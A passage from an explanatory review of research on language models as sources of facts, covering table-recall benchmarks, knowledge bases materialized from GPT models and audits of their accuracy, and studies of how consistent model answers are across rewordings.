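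A tolerance of 10% is reasonable for a rough comparison of areas but not for applying a cutoff. If a model underestimated the area of a 5,300-square-mile county by 8%, it would give 4,876, and a filter for areas above 5,000 would wrongly remove the county. The tolerance is even looser for dates, because the benchmark reduces them to years and treats the years as numbers. Taken literally, the rule would accept any birth year from 1744 to 2130 for someone born in 1937. The tolerance therefore inflates some scores, and the strict matching of names lowers others.

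The obvious remedy is to ask for fewer columns at a time, as Galois does when it lists the keys first. Berkovitch and colleagues found that GPT-4 recalled 40.6% of the keys when it wrote whole tables and 55.8% when it listed only the keys.

### Rows that are missing

The model returned 51 counties, and a user who didn't know that there are over 3,000 could not tell how incomplete the table was. The problem is worse if the user asks for a total or an average, because the model then returns only a number and the user can't see which rows went into it.

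A table of the right length may still contain the wrong rows. Saeed and colleagues found that GPT-3's tables were on average only 1% longer than the correct ones, but tables that are too long can cancel out tables that are too short in such an average.

*ElephantBench*, a test introduced in *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), separates incomplete answers from false ones. It asks about little-known facts for which there are several verified accounts. Recall is complete if the model gives all of them and nothing incorrect, and partial if it gives only some and nothing incorrect. Any incorrect answer makes the response a failure, as does giving none of the accounts. The test then calculates

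K = complete / (complete + partial)

If a model gave 30 complete, 50 partial and 20 failed responses, K would be 30/80, or 0.375. Most of the 80 error-free answers would be incomplete.

Completeness is also the aim of a competition at the 2026 workshop on Automated Knowledge Base Construction (AKBC). Each system receives a subject and a relation and must return every correct object. There may be none (Mauritius has no land borders), one (the Dominican Republic borders only Haiti) or many (the winners of the Turing Award). The six relations also include areas, stadium capacities, stock exchange listings and cities of death. Systems must work closed-book, without further training, using models with at most 32 billion parameters in total. A number counts as correct if it is within 5% of the true value.

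REAP, the system that Bui and colleagues entered, separates recall from formatting. In the first stage, the model writes what it can recall as free text. In the second, code extracts the answers into a list, and REAP uses the model only when the text is too irregular for the code. The first-stage prompts differ by relation. For land borders, the model goes through the country's eastern, western, southern and northern boundaries in turn. For awards, REAP sends one general prompt, four prompts for successive periods, and one for less prominent or non-Western winners, then merges the results.

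Using the 24-billion-parameter Mistral-Small, REAP achieved an average F1 of 0.62 over all the subjects in the final test. The organisers' baseline scored 0.30, but its model had only 9 billion parameters. A fairer comparison uses Mistral-Small both with and without REAP's prompts. On the validation set, it scored 0.65 with them and 0.43 when asked directly. The improvement must come from better recall and formatting, because the parameters were the same.

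The final scores varied greatly by relation:

| Relation | F1 |
|---|---|
| Land borders | 0.95 |
| Area | 0.77 |
| Stock exchange listings | 0.73 |
| City of death | 0.53 |
| Award winners | 0.37 |
| Venue capacity | 0.23 |

Land borders are well documented and the lists are short. Venue capacities were difficult partly because the model confused small venues with larger ones that had similar names. Award lists can be very long, with 229 names for the Nobel Prize in Physics, and had to be split by period. On the validation set, the score for awards was 0.25 with a separate prompt for each period and zero without. These scores are rough because each set contained only ten awards.

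REAP's 0.62 is probably not the best score of 2026, since AKBC's *11th Workshop on Automated Knowledge Base Construction* (2026) lists 17 papers on competing systems and REAP is not among the three prize winners. It is still well above the 0.405 that earned *Combining Self-Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Divide-and-Conquer for Language Model-based Knowledge Base Construction* second place in 2025. But every team that year had to use the same model, so part of the rise may come from teams being free to choose a larger one in 2026.

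Dividing a list into periods or regions works best if the divisions suit the way a model produces lists. Schrader and colleagues looked inside models and found that they first retrieve candidates, then sort them into a customary order, such as alphabetical or chronological, and then select the next item. Prompts that ask for a different order make the lists much less complete. Someone who wants the German states ranked by area would therefore do better to ask for them alphabetically, with their areas, and sort them in a spreadsheet.

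None of these methods can confirm that a list is complete. A model that has stopped producing new rows may still have left some out. Satriani and colleagues raised Galois's usual limit of ten rounds of requests to 20, which improved the score by just 0.06% and used 24% more tokens. Counting the rows reveals missing ones only if the user already knows the correct total, such as 16 for the German states.

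## How does a knowledge base written out by a model compare with real records?

One table shows only a small part of what a model can recall, and only on a subject the user thought to ask about. To see more, researchers prompt a model millions of times and save its answers as a knowledge base that anyone can browse and query, a process called materialization. The result can be compared with real records on a large scale, though most of what a model writes out has no matching record.

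### From one name to millions of records

Hu, Nguyen and colleagues built GPTKB, the first very large knowledge base written out by a model, using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini (*Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, 2024). They started with the American engineer Vannevar Bush and prompted the model to list all the facts it could about him as triples. In the prompt, they suggested 50 to 100 facts or more for very popular subjects and 5 or 10 for less popular ones, because without this guidance the number varied too little between subjects. They also instructed the model to return an empty list if it had no facts about a subject.

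The objects of these triples become the next subjects. For example, the triples about Bush give his affiliation as MIT and his birthplace as Everett, Massachusetts. A second prompt has the model pick out the objects that are named entities, not dates, numbers or ordinary phrases. In early attempts, before this filter worked well, the process strayed into translations and facts about words.

The program then requests facts about each new entity, collects the new names from those answers, and repeats. It finishes each layer before starting the next, which is called breadth-first expansion. MIT is one step from Bush, Alan Turing is two, and Kyoto is three. By the tenth layer, the program had asked about 5.8 million names, and the model had returned facts for half of them.

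Because each prompt is separate, the raw triples contain many duplicates. The model used 788,000 relation names, including "instanceOf", "isA" and "InstanceOf" for the same relation. The program merged a rarer name into a more common one if the vectors representing their meanings were close enough. It merged two entries for people if they had the same birth date, similar names and at least 30% of their triples in common, which catches pairs such as John F. Kennedy and John Fitzgerald Kennedy.

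The choice of seed matters little because general knowledge is densely linked. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) found that the results were robust to changes in seed and temperature but less robust to changes in language or model. Repeated runs produced similar amounts of material in rather different words. The paper also showed that a run limited to a narrow topic, such as ancient Babylon, can stop because it finds no new entities.

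### How many of the triples are true?

*GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the process with GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models of mid-2025. The run took 18 days, cost $14,136 and produced 100 million triples about 6.1 million entities.

The researchers could check only samples. For 1,000 random triples, software searched the web and passed the results to another language model, which judged whether they supported the triple. It rated 75.5% true, 5.0% plausible and 19.5% false. In a check of 100 triples by hand, 75% were true and 14% false. The 14% has a sampling error of about seven percentage points either way, so it is consistent with the 19.5%. Some triples could not be judged, mostly because part of the triple made no sense.

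To classify these errors, Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, checked random triples by hand until they had 50 that they could not verify as correct. In 32 of these (64%), the object was wrong, though usually related to the right answer. For example, one triple gives William McKinley as the current representative of Ohio's 7th congressional district. McKinley represented a different Ohio district in Congress in the nineteenth century.

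Nine triples (18%) had a doubtful subject, one that was non-existent, ambiguous or very obscure. John Stewart, a British Army officer who died in 1811, may well have existed, but the name is too common to identify him with confidence. The remaining nine had a dubious relation. In one, the "method" of the television series *Connections* was "tt0078588", its identifier in the film database IMDb. Ghosh and colleagues attribute these errors mostly to the merging of relation names, so the model may have stated the fact correctly before the software changed the relation name.

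Wrong values for real entities were much more common than invented entities when counted by triple. Invented entities may be more common when counted by entity, since web searches found no support for 11.3% of the entities sampled from GPTKB v1.5. The original GPTKB contains fictional characters called "Agent 71" and "Agent 72", which the model seems to have produced by continuing a series of numbers. Breadth-first expansion can make the problem worse, because a made-up name in one layer becomes a subject in the next, and the model may then supply a whole set of facts about it.

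The share of false triples also varied by domain, from 17.5% for locations to 27.3% for politics. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the model reflects polarized political discourse, but they did not test this. A simpler explanation is that political offices change hands, as in the McKinley example.

### Size, coverage and bias beside Wikidata

Wikidata has 113 million entities and 1.62 billion statements, about 16 times as many statements as GPTKB v1.5. Scholarly articles make up 38% of Wikidata's entities, people 10% and astronomical objects 7%, while in v1.5 people make up 19%, and films and companies about 2% each. The model also wrote 1.5 million triples about people's notable works and nearly a million about what someone or something is notable for. A database designer might hesitate to include a column for the latter, because what makes something notable is a matter of opinion.

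Only 43% of the entities in v1.5 also appear in Wikidata. The other 57% include both real people and places that no volunteer has entered and entities the model made up, and their absence from Wikidata does not show which are real.

The knowledge base leans heavily towards English-speaking countries. Americans account for 31.5% of the stated nationalities but 4.3% of the world's population, while Chinese people account for about 1% of the stated nationalities but 17.6% of the population. Population is only a rough comparison because the knowledge base includes historical figures, but that can hardly explain a gap this large.

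The results for gender are less stable. GPTKB v1.5 has 1.16 female entries for every male one, compared with about 0.2 in Wikidata. Ghosh and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model's developer corrected for gender bias. However, only about 22% of the people in v1.5 have a stated gender, so the ratio may depend more on when the model states a gender than on which people it covers. GPTKB 2.0, built from a newer model, reverses the balance, with 70,000 male entries and 34,000 female ones. The number of women in either version therefore describes that model's output and is very weak evidence about the world.

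A materialized knowledge base is also only as current as the model's training data. The number of 2024 deaths listed in GPTKB v1.5 drops sharply from June, the month OpenAI gives as GPT-4.1's cutoff. Wikidata's volunteers can add a death on the day it happens and attach a source, whereas no triple in GPTKB has a source.

### Entities that share a name

Wikidata gives each entity its own identifier, so the city of Munich and the 2005 film *Munich* have separate records. GPTKB v1.5 identified entities by name alone. Ghosh and colleagues found over 4,000 family relationships in which a fictional character became a real person or the reverse. For instance, the wife of the title character in the musical *Hamilton* became the historical Eliza Hamilton when the program then requested facts about her.

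*Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) presents GPTKB 2.0, in which each entity has an identifier, a name, a one-sentence description and a list of other names. GPT-5.1 supplied the facts and wrote the descriptions, while the cheaper GPT-5-mini detected entities and matched them.

Suppose the knowledge base already contains the city of Munich, and GPT-5.1 then produces the triple (Mathieu Amalric, notableWork, Munich). The program finds the five existing entities with the most similar names and gives GPT-5-mini their descriptions along with the new triple. GPT-5-mini can pick one of the five, answer that none fits, or answer that it is unsure. A city cannot be an actor's notable work, so GPT-5-mini should answer that none fits.

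GPT-5.1 then writes a description of the new entity, in this case a film. The program compares this description with those of existing entities that have exactly the same name, in case the first search missed a match. If none match, the film gets its own identifier. When the program later requests facts about the film, it includes the description in the prompt, so the answers should be about that film.

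The extra comparison is for very common names. GPTKB 2.0 has 309 separate entities called "Faculty of Law", too many for a list of five candidates.

In all, the process reduced 2.3 million names to 1.6 million entities. Hu and colleagues checked 100 merges of entries with the same name and found that 98 were correct. One of the two errors combined two noblewomen called Eleonora Gonzaga who lived about a century apart. Of 100 merges of entries with different names, 91 were correct.

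GPTKB 2.0 lists 30 members of the eurozone, down from 365 when entities were identified by name alone. The correct number is 21, and the excess comes partly from separate entries for countries and their governments. Like a database, and unlike a prompted model, a materialized knowledge base has stored rows that a query can count the same way every time, but the count can still be wrong.

### Did accuracy rise from 75% to 94.5%?

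One of the researchers checked 200 triples from GPTKB 2.0 by hand and rated 94.5% true and 2% false. A second researcher, who checked 100 of them, rated 90% true. An automatic judge that searched the web rated 92.8% true and 0.5% false. These figures look far better than those for v1.5, but the versions differ in many ways besides accuracy:

| | GPTKB | GPTKB v1.5 | GPTKB 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model supplying the facts | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
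| Triples | 101 million | 100 million | 38.4 million |
| Entities | 2.9 million | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
| Cost of model use | $3,500 | $14,136 | $6,992 |
| Entities also in Wikidata | 37% | 43% | 63% |
| True, checked by hand | not reported | 75% | 94.5% |
| True, automatic judge | 31% | 75.5% | 92.8% |

The automatic judges also differed. The first version's judge rated another 61% of triples plausible, so its 31% cannot be compared directly with the later scores. For GPTKB 2.0, the judge was also given GPT-5.1's description of the subject. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) report in *GPTKB 2.0* that, without the description, the judge rated only 80.0% of the triples true and 7.7% false.

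The description may help by clarifying what a triple is about, since "Munich" could refer to a city or a film. But the model under test also wrote the description, and a judge may treat it as evidence. Hu and colleagues acknowledge both effects without separating them. In an earlier trial, they rated 83.5% of GPT-5.1's triples true by hand without seeing the descriptions, so 80% to 95% is a reasonable estimate of accuracy.

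The judge's web search method affects the false rate even more. Hu and colleagues had three models judge triples from GPTKB 2.0 without descriptions. Llama 4 Scout, which received the results of a fixed search, rated 19.9% of them false. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote their own search queries, rated 1.7% and 1.4% false, and classed many more as plausible. The share rated true varied much less, from 76.2% to 83.9%.

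The judge for v1.5 was also a Llama model with a fixed search, so the v1.5 results are best compared with Llama 4 Scout's. The share of true triples rose from 75.5% to 79.9% between the two, and the share of false ones stayed at about 20%. The comparison is imperfect because the Llama models differ and the knowledge bases were built with different prompts. The GPTKB 2.0 prompts called for 25 to 50 facts about popular subjects instead of 50 to 100, which may have left out some weaker facts. The newer version is probably more accurate, but by much less than the difference between 75% and 94.5%.

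### An encyclopedia checked claim by claim

*LLMPEDIA* uses the same method to generate articles instead of triples. GPT-5-mini, a small and inexpensive model, again started from Vannevar Bush. For each subject, it planned an article, wrote it, and marked the names that deserved their own articles. Software and the model then discarded general terms such as "engineer" and merged names for the same thing. About 70 million marked names yielded just over a million new subjects.

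To check an article, another model, GPT-4.1-nano, extracts up to ten claims that each state a single fact. The program looks up evidence using only the subject's name, so that the article cannot influence what it finds. GPT-4.1-nano then gives each claim one of three verdicts:

- Supported: the evidence states the claim, or the claim follows directly from it.
- Refuted: the evidence states something incompatible with the claim. If the claim is that a school opened in 1920, evidence that it opened in 1850 refutes it.
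- Insufficient: the evidence does not settle the claim. If it mentions only the school's location, it leaves the founding year open.

The judge may not treat a missing mention as a refutation. Without that rule, it might count a true but little-known fact as false.

The researchers drew 1,000 articles at random from the million GPT-5-mini wrote. Wikipedia had articles on 567 of the subjects. For those subjects, it supported 68.4% of the claims, refuted 1.2%, and did not have enough information to judge 30.5%. For the 1,000 subjects with the most-edited Wikipedia articles, it supported 86.0% of the claims.

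The supported share also fell with distance from the seed. The table gives the share of subjects that Wikipedia covers and the verdicts for those subjects.

| Steps from Vannevar Bush | In Wikipedia | Supported | Refuted | Insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 92% | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| 3 | 84% | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| 4 | 67% | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
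| 5 | 55.5% | 69.0% | 1.2% | 29.8% |
| 6 | 51% | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

The first row covers only ten articles, but the trend continues through the others. The verdicts include only subjects that Wikipedia covers, so missing articles cannot directly explain the trend, but Wikipedia's articles on obscure subjects are probably shorter and leave more claims unaddressed. Most subjects lie at least four steps from the seed, so the overall score depends heavily on how long the process ran, and a shorter run with the same model would have scored higher.

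### Is the main failure "silence, not error"?

*LLMPEDIA* concludes that the model's main failure in long texts is "silence, not error". However, the "silence" is a lack of evidence, since GPT-5-mini made a definite statement in every case. If the supported and refuted verdicts are all right, the true share could be anywhere from 68.4%, if every claim with insufficient evidence is false, to 98.8%, if every one is true. If a quarter of the claims with insufficient evidence were false, nearly 9% of all claims would be false, about seven times the refuted share. The paper concedes that these claims may be little-known facts or plausible hallucinations, and that there isn't enough evidence to determine which.

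Some claims that Wikipedia cannot confirm are true. On the model's page about the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Wikipedia supported four of ten claims and did not have enough information to judge the other six. The researchers found support for five of those six on other websites. But this is one page about a well-documented conference, so it does not show how accurate the model is on subjects several steps further from the starting point.

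The low refuted share is weaker evidence than it looks, because invented details are hard to contradict. If a model invents an award for an obscure scientist, hardly any document will state that she did not win it, so the claim will count as insufficient rather than refuted. A wrong birth date is much easier to refute, because the right one may be on record.

Entirely invented subjects are even less likely to count as errors. Of the 1,000 random subjects, 433 were missing from Wikipedia. The researchers searched other websites for these and found usable evidence for 311, for which they rated 57.6% of claims supported and 0.6% refuted. They left the other 122, which had no usable evidence, out of both sets of results. Some of these are probably real but obscure, but an invented subject would most likely be among them too.

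The claims that nobody could check are also likely to be wrong more often than the checkable ones. A fact that many documents mention is easier for a model to learn and for a judge to confirm, and a claim without support in Wikipedia probably had less support in the training data too.

In GPTKB v1.5, the share of true triples stayed roughly constant from layer to layer, even as fewer of the entities appeared in Wikidata, which suggests that accuracy need not fall sharply for obscure subjects. But a person who checked its triples by hand rated 14% false, far more than 1.2%. This shows that a materialized knowledge base can contain many outright errors, though the 14% can't be applied to GPT-5-mini, because GPT-4.1 wrote those triples under a different prompt.

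The 68.4% figure is not a firm lower limit either, because a person who reviewed 33 of the supported verdicts disagreed with four. By these figures, Wikipedia rarely contradicts GPT-5-mini, but about 30% of the model's claims on subjects with a Wikipedia article are neither supported nor contradicted. Someone who needs a reliable record would have to treat those claims as unconfirmed.

### Volunteered and requested facts

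A materialized knowledge base contains what a model wrote down, which can differ greatly from what it knows. For *LLMPEDIA*, the researchers also ran DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B from the same seed and compared the first 120,000 subjects from each of the three models. Only 7.3% of all the subjects appeared in all three sets, which the researchers take as a sign that the models' knowledge differs. But early choices of links affect everything that follows, and all three runs stopped long before they ran out of subjects, so a model with no article on a subject might still write a good one if asked.

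An audit checks only the facts the model wrote down, so it can make the model look more accurate than a test with set questions would. For example, a model might be able to correctly recall 40 of the 100 recorded facts about a town. If it writes down the 20 it recalls best and gets 19 right, an audit will measure its accuracy as 95%. If someone asks about all 100 facts, it will get at most 40 right, apart from lucky guesses. A database user is like the person asking, because they need a particular value and can't use a different fact instead.

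*Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) measured both sides of this trade-off. The study gave 20 models GPTKB's original prompt for 500 entities and compared the resulting triples with Wikipedia and other web pages. Precision was the share of a model's triples that these sources supported, and recall was the share of the sources' facts that the triples covered. Unlike *LLMPEDIA*'s refuted share, this precision measure counts unconfirmed triples against the model.

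| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 82.7% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.1% | 26.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2% | 24.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39.3% | 34.9% |

GPT-5 Nano, the smallest OpenAI model in its series, had the highest precision of the 20 models because it stated so few facts. No model's recall exceeded 35%. Low recall does not prove that a model lacks the missing facts, since no prompt asked for them specifically, and few people would mention every detail in 20 web pages. But an audit that checks only the facts a model happens to state leaves many others untested.

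Precision tended to fall when the models produced more triples. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 11 triples per entity at a low reasoning setting and 23 at a high one. Its recall rose from 17.2% to 30.6%, while its precision fell from 70.8% to 54.2%. Giordano and Razniewski also varied the number of facts suggested in the prompt. DeepSeek V3.2's precision was 55.6% with the smallest suggested range and between 31% and 36% with the larger ones.

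An audit can give a model a lower score than a benchmark does. Ghosh and colleagues contrast the 75% for GPT-4.1's triples with its 90.2% on MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge, and *LLMPEDIA* draws a similar contrast for GPT-5-mini. But MMLU is multiple choice, so a model can score well by recognizing facts that it could not have produced unaided. Requests for tables are closer to ordinary database use, and GPT-4.1's whole-row score in RelationalFactQA was far below 75%. A whole row is harder to get right than a single triple, but the table request also gave the model no choice of subject or column.

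Giordano and Razniewski also chose the subjects themselves, giving three models the names of 100 things that do not exist, including the Valdora Strait and the Helios Prize for Digital Arts. The prompt still told the models to return an empty list for an unknown subject, but GPT-5.4 produced 213 triples about 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 produced 1,944 about 43, and Llama 4 Scout produced 617 about 91.

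## Does the model give the same answer however the question is put?

Unlike a database, a language model may give a different answer when asked about the same fact in a different way. How often this happens depends on what changes in the question, how well known the fact is, and which model is used.

### Kinds of consistency

Researchers do not agree on what consistency means. *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies from 2019 onwards and found many narrow definitions, some of which contradicted each other. For factual questions, the main kinds of consistency differ in what the questioner changes. The table illustrates them with the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

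| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The same question, asked five times |
| Wording | "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" and "Which venue hosted the first Oasis gig?" |
| Direction | "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?" |
| Task format | "True or false: Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk" |
| The fact itself, to a linked one | "Who played at the Boardwalk on the date of the first Oasis gig?" |

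Some facts follow logically from others. If a model names one person as another's spouse, it should also give the reverse, because the relation is symmetric. Under transitive consistency, a model that places Everett in Massachusetts and Massachusetts in the United States should also place Everett in the United States. Novikova and colleagues also list consistency across languages, and cite work in which models gave different facts when asked in a different language.

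Variation between identical runs comes mostly from sampling, which the temperature setting controls. *LLM4Trust* (2026) measures this variation with an inconsistency rate, the share of questions for which five runs do not all produce identical output. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a model's agreement with itself on forecasting questions fell from 66% at a temperature of 0.2 to 30% at 2.0. Its accuracy stayed near 37% until the temperature passed about 1.6, so lowering the temperature below that point made its answers more consistent but no more accurate. Recalling facts is a different task from forecasting, but consistency probably doesn't guarantee accuracy there either. Even at a temperature of zero, the answer can still change when the question is reworded.

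### Measuring agreement

The usual measure for paraphrases is the share of pairs of answers that match. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, wrote 328 paraphrases for 38 relations and found that all the models of the time had poor consistency. Their test set, ParaRel, puts each fact to a model in 8.64 wordings on average, according to *Pre-training Language Models with Deterministic Factual Knowledge* (2022). With n wordings there are n(n − 1) / 2 pairs, so

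agreement = number of matching pairs / (n(n − 1) / 2)

Suppose a model is asked where the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born, in five different wordings, and answers Florence three times and Rome twice. Of the ten possible pairs of answers, three match on Florence and one on Rome, so the agreement is 4/10, or 0.4, even though 60% of the answers are Florence. The inconsistency rate is cruder because it would count this question the same as one with five different answers.

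Neither measure takes account of the truth, which here is Florence. Consistency and truth can combine in four ways:

| | True answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Consistent** | Every wording brings out Florence. | Every wording brings out Rome. |
| **Not consistent** | The user's wording brings out Florence, but others bring out Rome. | The user's wording brings out Rome, but others bring out Florence. |

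Someone who asks once cannot tell which of the four cases applies. Asking again in different words can show that an answer belongs in the bottom row, but it cannot separate the two cases in the top row, since some errors are as stable as correct answers. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) group both cases in the bottom row as randomness. They reason that a true answer that depends on the wording carries the same risk as a false one, because the next user may word the question differently.

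### Steady scores, changing answers

Different versions of a prompt can give similar overall scores but different answers to particular questions. Ganesh and colleagues, who looked at individual questions, call this prompt multiplicity. Earlier tests had suggested that wording hardly matters, because rephrasing the questions barely changed a model's overall accuracy.

A model's accuracy score can stay the same while many of its answers change. If a new version of the prompt turns 15 right answers wrong and 15 wrong answers right, the score doesn't change even though 30 answers did. Changes from one wrong answer to another don't affect the score either.

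Ganesh and colleagues tested 16 open models on eight sets of questions. On Med-HALT, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, they changed only the order of the options. They counted the option with the highest length-adjusted probability as the model's answer, so random sampling could not cause any of the changes. Llama2-13B-Chat scored about 35% with every order, with a standard deviation of 0.42 points, yet its choice changed at least once on 60.5% of the questions. They call this share ambiguity. It was 50% or more for five of the six models in their main results and 31% for the sixth, Llama3-8B-Instruct, although its accuracy was also about 35%.

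On one question about a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease, Llama3-8B chose different drugs when the order of the options changed. The Instruct version always chose tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy. An ordinary accuracy test would mark both models wrong and would not show this difference.

Ambiguity is a strict measure because a single deviation counts, and trying more orders can only raise it. Ganesh and colleagues also used a less strict classification, which treated a question as consistent if pairwise agreement was at least 0.8. With ten versions of a prompt, that allows one deviating answer (36 matching pairs out of 45) but not two. Models were consistently correct on only about 15 to 20% of questions in Med-HALT and TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, while their accuracy was roughly 25 to 30%. Most errors on TruthfulQA were consistent, presumably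 because the training text repeats the misconceptions. Errors on Med-HALT varied much more, as they would if the models were guessing.

These figures don't measure how often a current chatbot changes its answers, because the models date from 2024 or earlier and answered without a reasoning step, and people rarely ask for facts as multiple-choice questions. The order of the options may also affect a model's answers in ways that the wording of an open question does not.

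Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2025), in *LLMs as Repositories of Factual Knowledge*, asked 24 models open questions about 130 facts that change over time, such as a country's head of government, an athlete's team or a company's chief executive, and checked the answers against Wikidata. In one test they varied the name, asking about "Cristiano Ronaldo", "Ronaldo" and "CR7". In another they kept the name and varied the rest of the question. The table gives the agreement in both tests for five of the models. The last column is the share of facts for which at least one of three wordings produced the current answer.

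| Model | Agreement, names varied | Agreement, wording varied | Current answer at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91% | 94% | 80% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 89% | 98% | 57% |
| Llama-3 8B Instruct | 76% | 84% | 76% |
| Llama-3 8B | 32% | 25% | 57% |
| OLMo 1B | 28% | 20% | 37% |

ChatGPT was nearly as consistent as a database, giving the same answer to 98% of rewordings, but it had the current answer for only 57% of the facts. For another 35%, it gave an outdated answer that had once been right.

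The models trained to follow instructions were far more consistent than the others. The prompts may explain part of the gap, because only the instruction-trained models were told to answer with the name alone, and short answers match more easily. The figures for varied names may be too low, because some of the names are not true synonyms. The list treats "Mitsubishi", "Mitsubishi Motors" and "Mitsubishi Group" as one company, and a model that gives different chief executives for them could be right. But all the subjects are famous, and agreement would probably be lower for obscure ones. The newest of these models came out in 2024, so the table is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

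Mousavi and colleagues also tried to give models something like a database's identifiers. They marked every version of an athlete's name with the same tag and trained two small models further on the marked text. Agreement across names rose from 28% to 38% for GPT-2 but fell from 13% to 8% for OLMo 1B. Replacing every version with one standard name raised OLMo's agreement across names to 33% but lowered its agreement across wordings from 44% to 9%.

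### What linked facts reveal

Even when a model gives the same answer every time, misleading text in the prompt can change it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, collected 995 questions that the model Qwen3-30B answered correctly in all 30 of its samples. For example, when asked who served as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, the model always answered Marcelo Viana. The researchers then added misleading text to the prompts, such as a discussion in which other speakers agreed that the answer was Jacob Palis. Accuracy on the 995 questions fell from 100% to 33.8%.

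They looked for a way to predict which facts would survive. For each fact, they wrote about eight related questions, known as neighbours, on matters such as other events in Viana's career. They sampled the model's answers repeatedly and calculated

score = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

Here p is the share of correct answers to the main question, and p₁ to pₘ are the shares for its m neighbours. If the model always gets the main question right and gets four neighbours right 100%, 90%, 80% and 20% of the time, the score is the fourth root of 0.144, or about 0.62. A single neighbour that the model never gets right makes the score zero.

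Xu and colleagues ranked the facts that the models had answered with perfect consistency by this score, and compared the top 35% with the bottom 35%. When they added one piece of interfering text to simulate pressure from other speakers, Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell by 17.6% in the top group and 28.8% in the bottom one. The three other open models showed similar gaps. Checking neighbouring facts therefore helps identify answers that are more likely to hold up under pressure, but doesn't guarantee that they will. The score may also partly measure how much text about a person the model saw in training, since more text would help it answer both the main question and the neighbouring ones.

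*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar result with a different method. It measures a statement's stability by how often the statement stays above a probability threshold when the prompt adds other statements that the model does not reject. In 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject area, among statements that started out equally probable, the less stable ones shifted more when a user repeatedly challenged them.

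Symmetric relations are a harder test, because one fact determines the other. Ghosh and colleagues checked them in GPTKB v1.5, a knowledge base generated by GPT-4.1. The sibling relation, the most complete of the 20 they examined, appeared in both directions for only 23% of its triples, and the spouse relation for 16%. A database designer could write a rule to add the missing direction.

Some counterparts could be missing because GPT-4.1 had listed other facts about the second person instead. To check, Ghosh and colleagues took 100 spouse triples without a counterpart and asked the model for the second person's spouse. It returned the expected person in 9% of cases and nothing in 13%, and hallucinated in the rest. The model had already omitted the fact in all these cases, so the success rate for all married couples would be higher. Some of the original triples must also be false, and those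 have no true counterpart.

Ghosh and colleagues' conclusion that the model cannot judge whether a relation is symmetric seems too strong, because the second prompt in their test named only B and the model had to recall A. A model may well complete "if A is married to B, then B is married to…" correctly when both names are in the prompt.

### Facts that the parameters hold but a question misses

A model may answer inconsistently because it did not encode the fact and is guessing, or because it encoded the fact but fails to recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called WikiProfile to separate the two cases. It has ten questions on each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

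Two of the ten tests check whether the model has encoded a fact by recreating the context in which it probably appeared in training. In one, the model receives the article's text up to the point where the answer appears, typically about 100 words, and has to continue it. In the other, the same text is followed by a direct question. Neither test allows thinking, to prevent the model from working out the answer from other facts.

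Four more questions test whether the model can recall the fact without the article. Two follow the direction of the article ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?") and two reverse it ("Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?"). The two questions in each direction are worded differently. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions.

The researchers collected eight answers to each question. A question passes if more than half of the answers that the grader could mark right or wrong are right, so five out of eight is a pass and four is not. They then define:

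- Encoded: at least one of the two encoding questions passes.
- Known: all four recall questions pass.

Testing recall with and without thinking gives five profiles:

| Profile | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Yes or no |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
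| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

Of the 13 models, the strongest, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25 to 33% of them when they answered without thinking first. Among Google's smaller Gemma 3 models, the share of facts that were not encoded fell from 85% with 1 billion parameters to 23% with 27 billion, and recall failures made up a growing share of the remaining errors.

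The definitions make some gap inevitable, because a fact counts as encoded if the model passes one of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four. If a model passed each recall question 93% of the time, and the results were independent, it would pass all four only 75% of the time. But the definitions do not explain the whole gap. Even on the direct questions alone, with no reversal, GPT-5 recalled only 82.9% of the facts it had encoded. A stronger objection is that 100 words of context might help a model guess. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts, but another model did most of the selection.

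Calderon and colleagues compared questions close to Wikipedia's wording with more natural ones and found no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests. They compared the overall distributions of scores, so the result means that neither style of question was generally harder. It does not show how often the same fact passed in one wording and failed in the other. Ganesh and colleagues showed that many individual answers can change while the overall result stays stable, so this finding does not necessarily contradict the studies of paraphrases.

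### Little-known facts and reversed questions

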